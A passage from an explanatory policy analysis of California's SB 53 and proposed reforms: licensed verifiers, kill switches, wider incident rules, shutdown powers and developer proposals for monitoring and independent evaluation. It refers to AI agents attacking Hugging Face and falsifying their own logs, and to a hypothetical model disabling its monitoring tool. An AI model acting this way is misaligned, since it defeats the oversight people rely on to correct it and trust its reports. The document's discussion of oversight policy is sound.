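- having outsiders verify the "safety frameworks, transparency reports, and risk assessments" that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

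The second item probably refers to the internal-use summaries, though Newsom didn't name them. SB 53 doesn't call any of its four documents a "risk assessment", but the internal-use summary is the only account of a risk assessment that developers regularly file with the state. He could also have meant the assessments that developers summarise for the public when they release a model.

If the item does cover the summaries, a verifier could read the full assessment and see what the company left out, which SB 53 doesn't empower Cal OES to do. How much this would achieve depends on the standard the verifier applies. A verifier who checks only for accuracy would have to approve the statement "we found the risk acceptable" if that is what the company found. Under the order's wording, each verification organisation would decide which standards are adequate, so two verifiers could treat the same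 summary differently.

A verifier working inside the laboratory could learn about internal use without waiting for a filing. In the example of the 400 engineers, it might hear about the disabled logging tool the same week as the safety staff. The order doesn't specify whether the verifier would then have to tell the state, the public or only the company.

### The agency's recommendations

The agency responded with an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November and offered it as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES, which holds the internal-use summaries. The recommendations aren't binding unless the Legislature enacts them.

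Neither the Governor of California's account of the report nor the coverage by CalMatters and the Los Angeles Times mentions the internal-use summaries. The agency may still have addressed them, since a few pages can't cover everything in an 85-page report. But several of the recommendations would change what the state knows about internal use even if the summaries stayed the same.

| Recommendation | What the state could gain | What the public could gain |
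|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and deployment | Unredacted findings, including on models that only employees use | No right to read the findings, as far as the published accounts show |
| Companies report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours | More reports, and earlier ones | More material for the anonymised yearly report |
| Developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development | A measure of how much AI contributes to building AI | The same measure, if developers have to publish it |
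| Whistleblower protection extends to contractors and former employees | Accounts from people whom SB 53 doesn't protect | More material for the Attorney General's yearly report |
| Developers show that they can shut a model down | Evidence that the mechanism works | Unclear |

The first row would change the most. Licensed verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Instead of depending on a company's summary of its own assessment, the state would get results from a tester with less reason to play down a bad one.

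The arrangement would resemble the EU's, where the AI Office receives far more information than the public does, except that the EU's main document comes from the company itself. If the verifiers' findings stayed confidential, officials would know far more than they do now, but the public would know about as much as before. Legislators would have to state expressly whether the findings are confidential. SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't cover a verifier's findings about a released model, so a journalist could obtain them through a records request unless a new law exempted them or Cal OES persuaded a court that secrecy clearly served the public better than disclosure.

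The verifiers' independence matters more if the public can't read their work. CalMatters reports that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that weren't independent or competent enough. The agency also wants California to consider assigning evaluations to verifiers itself, instead of letting companies choose. A verifier that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Assignment by the state would remove much of that incentive, but licensing alone probably wouldn't, because a company could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier.

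Of the recommendations, disclosure of computing power is the most likely to give the public new information about internal use. The Governor's office describes the aim as transparency into automated AI research and recursive self-improvement. If companies had to publish the figure, it would be the first regular public disclosure about models in internal use that California required. But a company could double the figure by running one wasteful experiment, and the public couldn't use it to determine whether a model had ever escaped its controls.

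It isn't entirely clear whom the new rules would cover. The Governor's office promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", whereas UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Accounts of the limits on recursive self-improvement also differ. The Governor's office describes a power to cap it, but Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI calls the proposal a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A cap would affect reporting more than a ban would, because it would require regular information about how much of this work a company does.

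### Why a wider incident rule would matter for internal use

SB 53 places firmer duties on Cal OES for incident reports than for internal-use summaries, and gives it more freedom to share the reports. A wider definition of an incident would therefore bring some events inside companies under the stronger rules for incident reports.

In the example of the logging tool, safety staff found the problem on 15 March, but the company might not have to tell Cal OES anything until 1 April. If "loss of control" included a model disabling its own monitoring, a 48-hour deadline would require a report by 17 March. Cal OES would have to review it and could warn other agencies. The public would still learn nothing in March, but the yearly figures would include the case.

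For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have moved from 5 August to 23 July, counting from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Two days is shorter than the five days the EU's Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company often doesn't understand an incident that soon. METR's finding that the agents had falsified their own logs came out more than a month after the attack. SB 53 already handles this problem fairly well because it requires only a short first report, which the developer may amend.

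The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. A 48-hour rule would not have covered the Hugging Face incident if Cal OES had still read the four existing kinds of incident as it did in August. In his order, Newsom specifically asked for a definition that covers the recently reported incidents, and the Los Angeles Times gives Hugging Face as an example of what the agency wants companies to disclose. But a definition wide enough to include every failed escape could overwhelm Cal OES with reports about harmless tests.

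### Evidence for a shutdown order

The agency also proposes letting state officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the developer could challenge it and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed.

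This power would give someone in government a clear reason to read the internal-use summaries. An official deciding whether to shut down an unreleased model would surely meet the need-to-know rule. Quarterly summaries would usually arrive too late to reveal an emergency, but they could show whether it had been building for months.

A shutdown could also reveal information to the public that routine reporting doesn't. If the developer went to court, the state would have to defend its evidence, and some of it might become public even if the judge sealed the rest. Cal OES would have to investigate after each order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Other developers could learn from that guidance if Cal OES published it in enough detail.

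### What the companies have proposed

In August, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company supported mandatory monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to prevent models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

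This would close one gap in SB 53, which doesn't make clear whether testing a model counts as using it internally. OpenAI's wording expressly covers tests, and it fits the Hugging Face attack well. But the passages Engadget quotes cover monitoring and security, not who would read the results. A company could watch its agents closely, find an attempted break-in and record it in its own files without Cal OES or the public learning of it. Better monitoring would help the state only if companies also had to report what they found.

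Anthropic's June 2026 proposal deals more directly with the split between public and confidential information. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted versions of the company's latest risk report and system cards and have access to its most capable models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would then publish a review. The review would have to address whether the redactions were appropriate, whether they removed anything material, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's main claims.

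Under this arrangement, the public still couldn't read the secret passages, but an evaluator who had read them would tell the public whether the company had good reason to hide them. Evaluators couldn't copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but the company generally couldn't restrict anything else they published. Anthropic would give up the kind of control it had over METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

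The same method could work for internal-use summaries. An evaluator could compare the March assessment with the April filing and publish a sentence such as, "The summary omits two cases in which a model disabled its monitoring, and we consider them material." This would alert the public to the cases without explaining how the model disabled its monitoring. But Anthropic designed the proposal for risk reports and system cards, so legislators would have to extend it to Cal OES filings.

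The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. But the developer would still hire it, so the proposal leaves more room for pressure on the evaluator than the agency's idea of assigned evaluations. Combining the two, so that the state chooses the evaluator and the evaluator publishes, seems better than either alone.

### A state commission and the Carnegie study

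An earlier proposal, a ballot initiative for a seven-member California AI Safety Commission, would have bypassed the Legislature. The Attorney General prepared its official summary in February 2026, a step required before sponsors gather signatures. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes duties that would give the state more information. Companies would submit a safety plan to the commission and notify it before expanding a system's capabilities. SB 53 does not require that notice. Depending on what counted as an expansion, the commission might have learned about a new model before employees started using it.

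*Trust but Verify*, published six days before the agency's deadline, concentrates on making SB 53's existing approach work. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They also say that the choice of which incident reports to deal with first will shape the system for years. That choice would become much more pressing if the agency's wider definition became law.

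The study describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. This is a good reason to let legislators see at least anonymised findings from the internal-use summaries, since evidence that only a few people at Cal OES see can't do much to inform the next law. Several contributors to the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the study, now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the study before they moved.

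### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the closest American counterparts to SB 53, which inspired both, according to Ziosi and her co-authors. This influence doesn't establish whether developers must also send those states summaries about internal use, or how confidential such filings would be.

The answer matters in practice to California because SB 53's secrecy rules bind only its own agencies. If another state required a similar summary, that state's records law would determine who could read its copy, and a journalist refused by Cal OES could request the summary there. The summaries could also become more alike, because a developer that had to give one state a detailed account would save little by writing a vaguer one for California and might worry about explaining the difference. Audit results would be even easier to get if another state published them,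 since anyone in California could read them.

### Cost, security and capacity

Newsom raised the cost objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that the bill could restrict large companies' AI development at the expense of innovation that benefits the public. Continuous verification takes money and engineers' time, and the agency would add a surcharge to companies' audit fees. This objection would be weak if the duty applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, because they could afford it and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will accept third-party monitoring. But the same audit could be a serious burden for a small company covered by standards for "all AI developers". Legislators could avoid that by keeping SB 53's revenue threshold for verification and applying only simpler duties to everyone else.

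Security is the harder problem. Trade groups warned in 2025 that thieves might obtain the internal-use summaries, and unredacted findings about every major laboratory would be much more valuable to thieves. Each onsite verifier also adds another person who could leak or lose information. Anthropic's rule against copying and keeping confidential information would reduce the risk. Cal OES doesn't need to hold technical details such as the exact method a model used to disable a logging tool, so the state could go further by collecting only the findings and leaving those details on the company's premises, where officials could inspect them if necessary.

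That solution would make officials more dependent on verifiers, and it is unclear whether the state could cope. The state would have to license the verifiers, perhaps assign their work, review many more incidents and investigate every shutdown. Outside verifiers would take over much of the technical testing, but someone in government would still have to understand their findings and notice when one was wrong. As CalMatters describes it, the surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud for AI computing, rather than staff to do this work. If Cal OES received ten times as much information without more people to read it, the state could easily end up worse informed about the cases that matter.

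### What happens next, and federal pre-emption

Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Newsroom America quotes him as saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". In the statements quoted there and in CalMatters, he doesn't mention publishing more about internal use. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait.

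Congress could override some or all of these rules, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law (pre-emption). In March 2026, Newsom said he was responding to the Trump administration's moves to limit state regulation of AI in favour of a single national approach, according to CBS News' *California imposes new AI regulations on businesses*. But a president generally can't repeal a state statute by executive order, and in November California still treated SB 53 as in force and planned to extend it.

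Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". If federal law set only a minimum, California could keep the filings to Cal OES and add verifiers, but if it set a maximum, the state might lose both. Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. The public documents would probably survive federal pre-emption better than the confidential ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before California required them to, but companies have much less reason to keep sending Cal OES summaries that their customers never see.
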